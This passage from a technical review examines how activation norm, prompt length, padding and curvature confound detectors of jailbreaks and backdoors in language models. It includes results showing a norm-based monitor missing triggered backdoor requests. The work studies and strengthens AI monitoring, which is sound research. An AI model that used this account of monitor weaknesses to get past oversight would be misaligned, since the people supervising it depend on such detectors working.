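*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) found the same relationship in averages of word vectors, which are simpler than hidden states because a word's vector does not depend on its context. A classifier given only the average assigned sentences to one of eight length ranges with 45% to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the classifier did not depend much on which words long sentences contain. The norm fell as sentences got longer, most steeply among short sentences, as the formula predicts.

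A linear probe's expected score on averaged activations is the same at any prompt length, but dividing the activations by their norm can create a length effect. If $w \cdot m = 5$, the average raw score is 5 for both groups (leaving out $b$), but after division it is about 0.18 for the 10-token prompts and 0.24 for the 200-token prompts. The normalized vectors all have a norm of 1, but those for the longer prompts lie closer to the direction of $m$.

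Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured how text length affects cosine similarity in text encoders. They cut 20,000 political forum comments to between 10 and 150 words and divided each pooled vector by its norm. With the DeBERTa encoder, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. It rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. The size of the effect evidently depends on the encoder, so researchers need to measure it for the model whose hidden states they use.

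### Padding and magnitude maps

Software that processes several prompts at once usually needs them to have the same number of tokens, so it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. A mask keeps the model from attending to the padding. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) reports that without the mask, even small amounts of padding can shift hidden states.

Padding can also affect a detector when the model masks it correctly but the pooling step does not. Suppose a program sets the activations at padding positions to zero and then averages over all 500 positions. The average has 4% of its correct norm for a 20-token prompt and 80% for a 400-token prompt, so the norm mostly measures token count.

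Padding and length both affect how the magnitude maps in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* should be interpreted. Kadali and Papalexakis computed the norm at every layer and token position, averaged it separately over benign prompts and jailbreaks, and compared the logarithms of the averages. The two maps looked broadly similar, especially for Llama and Mistral. The researchers interpret the small local differences as subtle changes caused by jailbreaks rather than a general disruption of the model.

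The paper describes the token dimension of its data as the padded length, but does not state whether the researchers masked the padding or matched the lengths of the two classes. If padding stayed in the averages, the average norm at position $t$ would be

$$\bar M(t) = q(t)\,r + \bigl(1 - q(t)\bigr)\,p$$

where $q(t)$ is the share of prompts that have a real token at that position, $r$ is the average norm of real tokens and $p$ is that of padding. For example, let $r$ be 20 and $p$ be 10. If 80% of jailbreaks but only 20% of benign prompts reach position 100, their averages are 18 and 12, although the real tokens have equal norms. With padding excluded, later positions would still represent only the longer prompts in each class. None of this establishes an error in the study. It means only that the published description can't separate an effect of jailbreaks from an effect of length.

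The study's detector does not use the maps themselves. It arranges the hidden states at one layer as a three-way table $H$ of prompts, positions and coordinates, and approximates each entry by

$$H_{n,t,j} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{jr}$$

The 20 numbers $a_{n1}, \dots, a_{n20}$ are the features of prompt $n$. With $b$ and $c$ fixed, doubling every hidden state in a prompt doubles its features, so they depend directly on the norm. They could also depend on prompt length. If a component has large values of $b_{tr}$ only at late positions, its feature may differ between prompts with real tokens there and prompts with padding.

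Classifiers trained on these features separated jailbreaks from benign prompts well, starting in the early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it converts tokens to vectors. But prompt length and vocabulary would also be available in those layers, and a length-only baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also used the scores to intervene in a Llama model without safety training, skipping the layers whose estimated jailbreak probability exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting incoherent answers as successes, and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't rule out length or norm as the source of the scores. The method skips layers only for prompts with high scores, so the benign answers may have stayed intact because their prompts rarely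 triggered it.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A norm can respond to a real change in a model and still be a poor detector of the change that matters. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested this on backdoors, which are secret phrases that cause a model to abandon its safety training. For each prompt, they measured the norm of the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states, using the middle layer at the point where the model begins its answer. They did not pool all the tokens because massive activations heavily skewed the result.

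Each alarm threshold was the 98th percentile of scores on 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The tests covered five backdoored models. A good backdoor detector should flag harmful requests that contain the trigger and ignore those that don't.

| Model | Harmful requests with trigger flagged | Harmful requests without trigger flagged |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97.4% | 39.0% |
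| trojan2 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| trojan3 | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| trojan4 | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| trojan5 | 19.8% | 69.7% |

On three of the five models, the detector flagged harmful requests more often when the trigger was absent. The false alarm rate on the WildChat prompts was below 2%, so a test on ordinary prompts alone would have missed the problem. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that safety training and the backdoor both change the hidden states, and that a norm measures only how large a change is, not what caused it.

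Their own method compares hidden states with directions derived from the changes in the model's weights. It caught 98.7% to 100% of the triggered requests, with a false alarm rate under 2%. This method also monitors more layers and tokens, so the comparison does not show how much using direction instead of norm helps. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares two scores more directly on eight backdoored models and finds that a cosine score generally separates triggered prompts more sharply than the norm of the difference.

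A larger response does not necessarily make harmful prompts easier to identify. In one control experiment, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* inserted three learned vectors into a Llama model's input and compared them with random vectors of the same norms. The learned vectors produced a response about 22 times as large, but a linear classifier that used the responses to identify harmful prompts had an AUROC of 0.931 with the learned vectors and 0.944 with the random ones.

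### What normalization removes

Researchers can reduce the influence of norm in several ways, but none fully solves the problem. In the table, $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ in a reference set, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.

| Method | Formula | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit normalization | $h / \lVert h \rVert$ | The size of the whole vector | The dominance of very large coordinates |
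| Per-coordinate scaling | $(h_j - m_j)/s_j$ | Differences in scale between coordinates | Correlations and the overall size of a deviation |
| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$ | Differences in scale and correlations | The overall size of a deviation |

The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after whitening. Moving a hidden state twice as far from $\mu$ in the same direction doubles this distance, which is why *Mahalanobis++* normalizes the vectors first.

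Per-coordinate scaling and whitening remove no information that a linear probe could use. Some new choice of $w$ and $b$ reproduces the old scores exactly, although training may not find it if large weights are penalized. Unit normalization does remove information, because vectors that differ only in norm become identical.

Unit normalization works poorly on tokens with massive activations. A token with a coordinate of 2,600 becomes a vector that points almost entirely along that coordinate, and an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to less than 0.0001. Excluding such tokens before pooling avoids this. Normalizing each token before averaging also limits the influence of the first token, but the norm of the average still depends on the number of tokens.

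The other methods have drawbacks too. Per-coordinate scaling magnifies coordinates that hardly vary in the reference set, so small random changes in them can look important. If the reference set includes massive activations, they inflate $s_j$ and hide smaller changes in the same coordinates. Whitening needs an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when $d$ is 4,096. With 4,096 or fewer reference prompts, the matrix has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it.

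When Liu and Shu tried to remove the shared direction that causes trouble in DeBERTa by subtracting the average vector and normalizing again, the length effect changed shape but did not disappear. The average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. They also found that this correction could reverse a real effect in another experiment. They prefer to compare texts only with others of similar length and leave the vectors uncentered. With all three encoders, this method removed an apparent difference between two political groups that had come mostly from changes in comment length.

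### When the norm carries information

Normalization could discard a useful signal if a model responds to an attack with unusually large hidden states. To test how much information the norm contains, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on raw hidden states, unit-normalized hidden states and the norm alone, using four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Across seven models, the normalized probes were about as accurate as the raw ones, and the norm-only probes stayed near chance. This was also true of Gemma, even though its norms vary widely.

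Their datasets did not include jailbreaks or prompt injections, so activation norm may still carry a signal for attacks. Each task also drew both classes from one dataset, which probably reduced the differences in length and formatting that the norm could reflect. On a benchmark that combines two collections, a norm-only probe could do much better for reasons unrelated to harm.

The norm clearly affects how a model works. Aparin and Gaintseva also tested steering, which changes a hidden state during generation to push the model toward a concept. When they rotated hidden states strongly toward a concept and then increased the norm by 20%, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, fell by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the concept itself was small. One possible reason is that later layers add their outputs to the hidden state, and those additions matter less when the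 norm is larger.

Normalization may therefore do little harm when norms barely vary. Zhong and Raghunathan, for example, got very similar results from the raw score $w \cdot h$ and the cosine when they examined one backdoored model at a single token position. Where the two scores differ, both are worth reporting along with the norm-only score. If normalization lowers the AUROC, the norm contributed to the original result, but the drop alone doesn't show whether that contribution came from attacks or from length, padding and formatting. Comparing prompts with the same token count and template would help separate these causes.

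## What curvature statistics show when there is no signal

Curvature depends on length and norm too, and its value on meaningless data is not zero. A series of random vectors turns sharply at almost every point, and the size of the turn depends on whether the steps or the points are random. An angle measured on a jailbreak therefore means little unless it is compared with the angle that noise alone would produce.

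### Turning angle and Menger curvature

The turning angle $\theta_i$ at a point $x_i$ is the angle between the step into that point and the step out of it. Its cosine is the dot product of the two steps divided by the product of their sizes. At 0 degrees the path continues in a straight line, and at 180 degrees it doubles back. Multiplying every vector by the same number leaves the angle unchanged.

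Menger curvature is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle through three successive points. If the triangle they form has sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ and area $K$, then

$$\kappa_i = \frac{4K}{abc} = \frac{2\sin\theta_i}{\lVert x_{i+1}-x_{i-1}\rVert}$$

For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the turning angle is 90 degrees and the Menger curvature is 1.41. Multiplying all coordinates by ten leaves the angle at 90 degrees but reduces the Menger curvature to 0.141.

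*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence on scale by rescaling every step to length 1 before computing Menger curvature. For a turning angle $\theta$, the curvature is then $2\sin(\theta/2)$, or 1.41 at 90 degrees and 1.73 at 120 degrees. The paper presents this measure as a complement to the turning angle, but by this definition it is a function of the same angle, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

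### Random steps and random points

Suppose each step points in a random direction, independently of the step before, as in a random walk. The cosine between two such steps has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. With $d$ = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, so the angles have a mean of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees.

Now suppose the points, rather than the steps, are independent. Three points form a triangle, and the turning angle at the middle point is 180 degrees minus the triangle's interior angle there. The interior angles add up to 180 degrees, so the three possible turning angles add up to 360 and average 120. If the points all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be in the middle, so the expected turning angle is exactly 120 degrees in any number of dimensions.

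In high-dimensional space, almost every single angle is also close to 120 degrees. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the points and $S$ their variance summed across coordinates. The two steps share the middle point, which enters them with opposite signs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_2-x_1)\cdot(x_3-x_2)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_2-\mu\rVert^2 = -S$$

Each step has an expected squared size of $2S$, so the cosine between consecutive steps is about $-S/2S = -1/2$, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. With 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, the spread around that angle is about 0.8 degrees. The order of the points is meaningless, but a researcher who expected 90 degrees would find the typical angle more than 30 standard deviations too large and might conclude that the path turns sharply for a reason.

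Many series lie between these two cases. If the vectors vary around a fixed center, with correlation $\rho$ between neighbors and $\rho^2$ between vectors two places apart, the cosine is about $-(1-\rho)/2$. The angle is 120 degrees at $\rho = 0$ and 104.5 degrees at $\rho = 0.5$, and it approaches 90 degrees as $\rho$ approaches 1.

The appropriate baseline therefore depends on whether the trajectory runs across layers or across tokens. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so independent steps are a reasonable starting point for trajectories across layers. Across tokens, each hidden state belongs to a different token, so assuming independent points is usually more accurate, although attention and shared context make neighboring states correlated.

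The spread also depends on how many directions the vectors really use. Hosseini and colleagues measure this with the participation ratio

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of the data. For random steps, the standard deviation of the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}}$. If the steps have 4,096 coordinates but an effective dimension of only 30, their angles vary by about 10.5 degrees instead of 0.9.

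### Drift and noise

A path can also have a real direction that noise partly hides. Let each point be $x_t = x_0 + t\,m + e_t$, where $m$ is a steady drift and $e_t$ is independent noise with summed variance $S$. Each step is then $m + e_{t+1} - e_t$. The drift adds $\lVert m\rVert^2$ to the product of two successive steps and to the squared size of each, so with $r = \lVert m\rVert^2/S$,

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2 - S}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + 2S} = \frac{r-1}{r+2}$$

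For $r$ = 0, 1 and 4, the angles are 120, 90 and 60 degrees. In this model, the turning angle measures the ratio of drift to noise. An angle of 90 degrees could come from either a random walk with no drift or a path whose squared drift equals its noise variance.

A smaller angle can result from stronger drift or weaker noise, and mean pooling weakens noise. Suppose a detector averages the token vectors at each layer and tracks the average across layers. If the noise is independent between tokens, averaging over $n$ tokens divides $S$ by $n$ and multiplies $r$ by $n$. With $r$ = 0.02 for a single token, a 10-token prompt has $r$ = 0.2 and an angle of 111 degrees, while a 200-token prompt has $r$ = 4 and an angle of 60 degrees. The longer prompt's path looks much straighter even though both prompts have the same drift.

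Curvature measures that do not use angles respond to noise too. On independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, Mohammad and Bayazıt's mean absolute curvature averages about $1.95\sigma$. A higher value may therefore mean only that the series is noisier.

### How norm affects curvature

Rescaling a whole path doesn't change its turning angles, but norm differences between neighboring points do. Independent vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. If three of them have norms $a$, $b$ and $c$, then

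$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{-\,b^2}{\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)(b^2+c^2)}}$$

| Norms of the three points | Cosine | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.50 | 120° |
| 1, 3, 1 | −0.90 | 154° |
| 3, 1, 1 | −0.22 | 103° |
| 3, 1, 3 | −0.10 | 96° |

A large vector in the middle makes the path shoot out and come back, which gives an angle near 180 degrees. A large vector at either end brings the angle closer to 90 degrees. (Any vector that all the points share cancels out of the steps, so for real hidden states $a$, $b$ and $c$ are distances from a common center.)

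One token with an unusually large norm in the middle of a prompt affects three turning angles. If its norm is 3 and the others are 1, the angles are 103, 154 and 103 degrees. They average 120 degrees, like the exterior angles of any triangle, so the mean angle stays the same while the maximum and variance rise.

An oversized token at the start affects only one angle, so no other angle offsets the change. In some Llama models, massive activations give the first token a norm more than 100 times the usual size. If the token vectors are independent and the first is that large, the first turning angle is about 90 degrees and the rest are about 120. The mean angle is then 116.3 degrees for a 10-token prompt and 119.9 degrees for a 200-token prompt. With 4,096 independent coordinates, single angles vary by less than a degree, so the mean angle would separate the short prompts from the long ones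 almost perfectly. Dropping the first token would remove the difference.

Growth in norm can also act as drift. If the average hidden state keeps its direction while its norm rises from 20 to 22 to 24 over three layers, the drift is 2 per layer. If the noise has a summed variance of 1, $r$ is 4 and the turning angle is 60 degrees, although only the norm changes systematically.

Menger curvature without rescaled steps depends on norm even more directly. Three independent points with unit variance in each coordinate are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. They form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the circle through them has a radius of $\sqrt{2d/3}$, so

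$$\kappa \approx \sqrt{\frac{3}{2d}}$$

In this no-signal case, unscaled Menger curvature is about 0.019 at $d$ = 4,096. It doubles when all the norms are halved and falls by about 9% when they are 10% larger. If unsafe prompts have larger or smaller hidden states for any reason, their curvature will differ from that of safe prompts even if the paths have the same shape.

### How length affects curvature

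A path with $n$ points has $n-2$ turning angles. On independent points these average about 120 degrees, so total curvature is about 960 degrees for 10 tokens and 23,760 degrees for 200. Like path length, it depends almost entirely on the number of tokens.

Prompt length affects the mean angle and the largest angle in the same way it affects mean-pooled and max-pooled token scores. Suppose the angles on independent points are roughly independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. A threshold of 125 degrees on the mean angle would then flag about 4% of 10-token prompts and almost no 200-token prompts. The largest angle in a 200-token prompt would exceed the largest in a 10-token prompt 96% of the time.

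A fixed window avoids these effects. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) averages the three most recent turning angles before each token, so every score uses the same number of angles. But a window cannot remove the preceding text's effects on the model itself.

Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B random walks on a grid whose squares were labeled with common words, then measured curvature over a five-token test walk. As the preceding context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the test walks became steadily straighter in the middle layers. The researchers attribute this to the model learning the grid's layout, since its predictions of valid moves improved at the same time. The change is real rather than an artifact of the statistic, but it is still a confound for a safety benchmark, because a passage late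 in a long jailbreak could have a different curvature from the same passage in a short prompt.

### Curvature across tokens in ordinary text

The use of turning angles on token sequences goes back to *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023). Hosseini and Fedorenko adapted a 2019 method that Hénaff and colleagues had used to study whether the visual system turns a sequence of video frames into a straighter path that is easier to extrapolate. They replaced frames with tokens and asked whether language models straighten sentences in the same way.

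Researchers ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT2-XL, an early open model from OpenAI, and measured curvature as the average turning angle in each sentence at each layer. Curvature fell from the early to the middle layers and, for some sentences, rose again near the end. In an untrained copy of the model, curvature did not change systematically across layers. Larger models straightened the sentences more, and the model's own continuations were straighter than the human originals.

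Most of these results are changes relative to the first layer. Subtracting that layer's value removes any baseline that is the same at every layer, so the main finding does not depend on whether chance is 90 or 120 degrees. The baseline matters for the absolute values, however. Hosseini and Fedorenko plot the curvature of single sentences on scales marked from 100 to 130 degrees. A sentence at 110 degrees seems to turn more sharply than chance if chance is 90 degrees, but it is straighter than chance if chance is 120 degrees. With the 120-degree baseline, the drift formula gives $r$ = 0.24, meaning that the squared drift is about a quarter of the noise variance. King and colleagues describe curvature in the early layers as near chance, which fits the 120-degree baseline better than the 90-degree one.

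*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that direction hardly persists from one word to the next at the layer used for prediction, and concludes that each word is effectively a fresh computation. But if persistence means the cosine between successive steps, unrelated hidden states would give −0.5, not 0. A value near zero would suggest a random walk, strongly correlated neighboring states, or a drift about as large as the noise.

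Curvature also varies with ordinary features of text. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that sentences with less predictable words had higher curvature in the middle layers. King and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.15 (roughly 2% of the variance) between recent curvature and the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. In the layers where paths were straightest, entropy correlated more strongly with curvature than with norm or step size. Jailbreaks with unusual wording could therefore have higher curvature than plain requests simply because they are harder to predict, though the effect is probably weak given the small correlation.

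King and colleagues also tested whether the link between curvature and entropy is causal by slightly changing single hidden states in the middle layers. Curvature and entropy reliably changed together only when the researchers moved a hidden state along directions that the text's preceding hidden states had recently followed. This is evidence that the geometry affects the model's computation. But these shifts may also change other information in the hidden state, so curvature itself need not be the cause.

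Punctuation and formatting also affect curvature. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that hidden-state paths briefly straighten at sentence boundaries, both across tokens and across layers. When Hosseini and colleagues tested repeated question-and-answer examples, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each repetition. In a task that asked for capitals, the answers showed no such trend, although the model answered correctly. Two collections with different sentence lengths or templates could therefore differ in curvature even if both are harmless.

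### Null models across layers

A null model replaces the data with a version that lacks the supposed signal. If a statistic takes the same value on both versions, it has not detected that signal. How informative the comparison is depends on which properties of the data the null model removes.

In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) use random directions as their null. They followed one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences through the layers of several models, most of them relatives of BERT, a text-encoding model from Google. They measured the angles between consecutive steps, took 90 degrees as the random baseline, and counted angles below 80 degrees as flat and above 100 as sharp. For each word, they also generated 1,000 artificial paths with the same step sizes but random directions. In the largest BERT model, 633 of 2,300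 angles were flat or sharp, compared with essentially none in the random paths. The researchers interpret such differences as evidence that the models' representation space is curved.

The result rules out independent steps in uniformly random directions. Di Sipio and colleagues describe their null as accounting for anisotropy, but uniformly random directions remove it. In BERT's 768 dimensions, random angles vary by about 2 degrees, so an angle more than 10 degrees from 90 is extremely unlikely. If the steps had an effective dimension of 30, about a third of the angles would be that far from 90 by chance. Sharp angles can also arise without any meaningful turn. Vectors that vary around a fixed center with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbors have an average angle of 101.5 degrees between successive steps, which counts as sharp.

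Di Sipio and colleagues also report the ratio of path length to the distance between its endpoints, which is the reciprocal of directness. In a random walk with $N$ steps of equal size, this ratio is about $\sqrt N$. The ratios for their null paths are close to this, at about 2.4 for 6 steps, 3.4 for 12 and 4.7 for 24. The ratio therefore can't be compared between models with different numbers of layers.

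How to interpret the ratio also depends on the null. For the largest BERT model, the observed ratio was 10.07, about twice the value expected for random steps. Independent points would give a ratio of about $N$, or 24. The path therefore looks more tangled than random steps but less tangled than a path through independent points. Random steps are the more natural null across layers, but neither null matches these models exactly because normalization also changes the vectors' size and position.

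Another of their experiments uses a more specific control, comparing sentences that differ by one word. Removing "river" from a sentence about a river bank changed the path of "bank" more than removing "yesterday" did. In BERT, the average difference in turning angle was 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) for the first edit and 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) for the second. Meaning is a plausible reason, but removing "river", which comes directly before "bank", also changes the position of "bank" and the word next to it. Removing "yesterday" doesn't change the position of "bank", because it comes later in the sentence.

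Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compare curvature between types of prompt, which is closer to how a safety detector would use it. On three small models, they found mean turning angles of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for simple variations in wording. They conclude that curvature reflects task complexity. These angles are all well below 90 degrees, so both types of path have strong drift. By the drift formula, $r$ in GPT-2 is about 8 for reasoning and 61 for wording variations. A difference in drift, noise or norm growth could produce that gap regardless of task complexity.

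The study's controls include shuffled layers, random weights and random labels. Shuffling the layers tells us little about the cause of a difference in curvature. In a random order, each of any three hidden states is equally likely to be in the middle, so the expected turning angle is exactly 120 degrees for every prompt. Any difference in mean curvature between two groups therefore disappears on average, whether it came from reasoning, harm, prompt length or norm, although a single random order can deviate from that average. Shuffling can show that a statistic depends on the order of the layers, but not why the statistic differs between groups.

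With random weights, the differences in curvature between prompt types fell below 0.05 radians. This is stronger evidence because the prompts keep their words and token counts. Neither the architecture nor averaging over different numbers of tokens is therefore likely to explain the result. However, random weights also remove massive activations and other norm patterns that develop in training, so the control cannot distinguish their effects from those of reasoning. The prompt types may also differ in pooling, since the researchers used the last content token for single-word concepts and the mean for longer prompts. The figures need independent confirmation because each type had only 30 prompts and the caption to one plot, on ambiguous words, attributes its main ratio to "mock data".

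| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions (Di Sipio and colleagues) | Number and size of steps | Drift, correlations between steps, anisotropy |
| Shuffled layers (Pandey and colleagues) | The hidden states and their norms | Their order |
| Random weights (Pandey and colleagues; Hosseini and Fedorenko) | Prompts, token counts, architecture | Everything the model learned, including its norm patterns |
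| Random labels (Pandey and colleagues) | All hidden states and paths | Every link between label and prompt, including length |
| Shuffled tokens (Hosseini and colleagues) | Words and token counts | Grammar, meaning, predictability |

In the shuffled-token control, Hosseini and colleagues scrambled the words of each passage and ran the model again. Straightening diminished, so it depends on the structure of the text and not on the architecture alone. But scrambling removes both grammar and meaning, so we can't tell by scrambling a harmful request which of the two affected its curvature.

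Suppose jailbreaks are longer than benign prompts, and a massive activation at the first token lowers the mean turning angle most in short prompts. The resulting difference between the classes would disappear with random labels, with random weights and, on average, with shuffled hidden states. These null tests remove the effect of length as well as any real safety signal, so a difference that disappears under them could still come from length.

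## Curvature and trajectory detectors compared with simpler ones

Developers of trajectory detectors expect the shape of a path of hidden states to reveal something that a single state doesn't. For example, a jailbreak may look harmful at one layer and harmless at the next. To show that shape helps, a study has to compare the detector with a single-layer probe and check whether length or norm could explain the score. If the study skips the length and norm checks, its score may or may not be an artifact.

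### Curvature between words

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CURVALID*, follow a prompt from word to word. Their detector, CurvaLID, does not use the hidden states of the model it protects. It passes word vectors from a text encoder through a small convolutional network, which the researchers trained to tell four harmless datasets apart. For two successive word vectors $u$ and $v$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, they define curvature as

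$$\text{TextCurv} = \frac{\theta}{1/\lVert u\rVert + 1/\lVert v\rVert}$$

The angle here is between the word vectors themselves, not between the steps from word to word. Curvature also increases with the vectors' norms. It is $\theta$ when both norms are 2 and $2\theta$ when both are 4. Yung and colleagues include the norms deliberately, because they expect words that carry more meaning to have larger norms.

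In the network's two layers, the average curvature was 33% to 46% higher for adversarial prompts than for benign ones, depending on the layer and the encoder. For the word vectors entering the network, the averages were 5.42 and 4.91, a difference of about 10%. The paper's main text doesn't separate the contributions of angle and norm. Norms that were a third larger would produce a 33% difference even if all the angles were equal.

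CurvaLID also uses local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data fill around a prompt. The estimate is proportional to $\mu/(w-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbors and $w$ is the distance to the farthest of them. If the neighbors are between 1 and 2 units away, with an average of 1.5, the ratio is 3. Moving every neighbor 9 units farther away raises the ratio to 21. A prompt can therefore get a high estimate simply because it is far from the reference data. The average estimate was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones.

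The main test used 1,200 benign prompts from the same four datasets that the network had learned to recognize, and 1,319 adversarial prompts from four others. A classifier that combined curvature and dimension was right on 99.2% of them. The test included no benign prompts from a fifth dataset, which might also have landed far from the first four. In a second test, with attacks in nine languages other than English, CurvaLID classified 99.4% of prompts correctly. The benign prompts again came from the four English datasets, so a program that just checked whether a prompt was in English could have done as well.

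Yung and colleagues considered and rejected the global intrinsic dimension of a prompt's words, which had a correlation of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with prompt length across their datasets. This is good evidence that global dimension was mostly measuring length. The main text gives no such correlation for the curvature and local dimension that the detector uses, so their dependence on length is unknown.

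### Angles that rate whole models

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses trajectories to rate models rather than individual prompts. Each trajectory follows a conversation from turn to turn, or a single prompt as it grows from an empty system prompt to the full request. At each point, the method takes the last token's hidden state from every layer and averages these vectors separately over the lower, middle and upper layers.

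Lin and colleagues then fit a subspace to the hidden states of benign prompts and measure the angle between each step and the direction that leads straight out of this subspace. Angles below 90 degrees mean the trajectory is moving away from benign prompts. They compare the distributions of these angles for benign prompts, jailbreaks, plain queries and an idealized refusal. The more the distributions for benign prompts and jailbreaks differ, the safer they judge the model to be. They report that the resulting rankings of more than 40 models agree closely with tests that attack the models directly, while using less than 1% as many tokens.

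Lin and colleagues compare sequences of different lengths by placing each point on a progress axis from 0 to 1, where its position is the distance covered so far divided by the total path length. This removes differences in total path length, but a sequence of 30 points still has far more angles than a sequence of four, and the halfway mark may fall at turn 2 in one conversation and turn 15 in another.

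The angle also has a default value that depends on the data. If successive points are independent, with total variance $S$ and variance $R$ outside the benign subspace, then

$$\cos\theta \approx -\sqrt{\frac{R}{2S}}$$

The angle is 120 degrees if half of the variance lies outside the subspace and 103 degrees if a tenth does. It moves toward 90 degrees as neighboring points become more alike. Jailbreaks and benign prompts could therefore have different angles just because their sequences grow in steps of different sizes.

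Such an effect would matter less here than in a prompt detector. If every model receives the same prompts, a length difference between jailbreaks and benign prompts affects all the models and can't easily explain why one ranks above another. Lin and colleagues also compare the base version of Qwen3-4B with a version given additional safety training and one with its safety training removed. The version with additional safety training separates jailbreaks from benign prompts most clearly. Since the three share an architecture, this comparison is better evidence than a ranking of unrelated models.

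### Curvature and the amount of movement

*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) studied how small changes in wording bend a token's path through the layers of two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. It used 20 sets of five short prompts. In one set, the neutral prompt advises the reader to practice a presentation "repeatedly", and the other four replace that word with "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately". The variants are nearly equal in length, so prompt length is well controlled.

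Manson measured step size and curvature in a space that gives more weight to directions with a larger effect on the model's next-token scores. Across the 100 prompts, curvature and step size correlated at −0.56 in Gemma and −0.89 in LLaMA. Manson suggests that LLaMA may limit the two together, so that a path either moves far or turns sharply.

The formula for curvature already makes a negative correlation likely. It is

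$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert a\rVert \sin\varphi}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $v$ is the path's velocity, $a$ its acceleration and $\varphi$ the angle between them. Like Menger curvature, it halves when a path doubles in size. Suppose three paths have exactly the same shape but step sizes of 1, 2 and 4. Their curvatures are in the ratio 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the correlation between step size and curvature is −0.93, although no path turns more sharply than another.

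A correlation of −0.89 is therefore evidence of a trade-off only if it persists when a scale-free measure, such as the turning angle, replaces curvature. Another of Manson's results suggests that step size accounts for much of the variation in curvature. A measure based on the angles between steps correlated with curvature at only −0.28 in Gemma and −0.01 in LLaMA.

Differences in scale also undermine the comparison between models. Manson describes Gemma's curvature as weak, and its average is about 2,000 times lower than LLaMA's. But the new words changed step size 400 to 600 times more in Gemma, so the two models operate on very different scales.

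In LLaMA, strongly worded positive prompts changed curvature more than moderate ones did ($p$ = 0.006). The difference was not statistically significant for negative prompts or for Gemma. The effects were small, since average curvature in LLaMA differed by less than 1% between neutral and strongly worded prompts. Manson suggests that curvature could serve as an alarm for risky outputs, but notes that the study lacks scrambled prompts, synonym swaps and random-weight models as null baselines.

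### Seven features across layers

*HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) builds a detector from the seven projection features mentioned at the start. These features summarize the cosine with a harm direction across layers: its final value, mean, total rise, curvature and monotonicity, the first layer where it passes a set threshold (the "onset layer"), and its value at that layer. A small neural network turns the seven numbers into a score.

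Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the model recognizes harmful intent gradually, so the shape of the series should be more informative than any single layer. Some of their results support this. Jailbreaks had the earliest onset (about layer 7) and the highest monotonicity (0.83), compared with about layer 19 and 0.58 for requests involving social stereotypes. On OLMo2-7B, an open model, HERALD scored higher with 1,000 training examples per class than two competing activation-based detectors did with the full training set.

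HERALD was trained on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested on eight benchmarks. Its average F1 ranged from 84.7 to 89.3 across four models. On the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, it scored 98.4 with OLMo2 and between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other three models. The best of four guard models scored 96.9.

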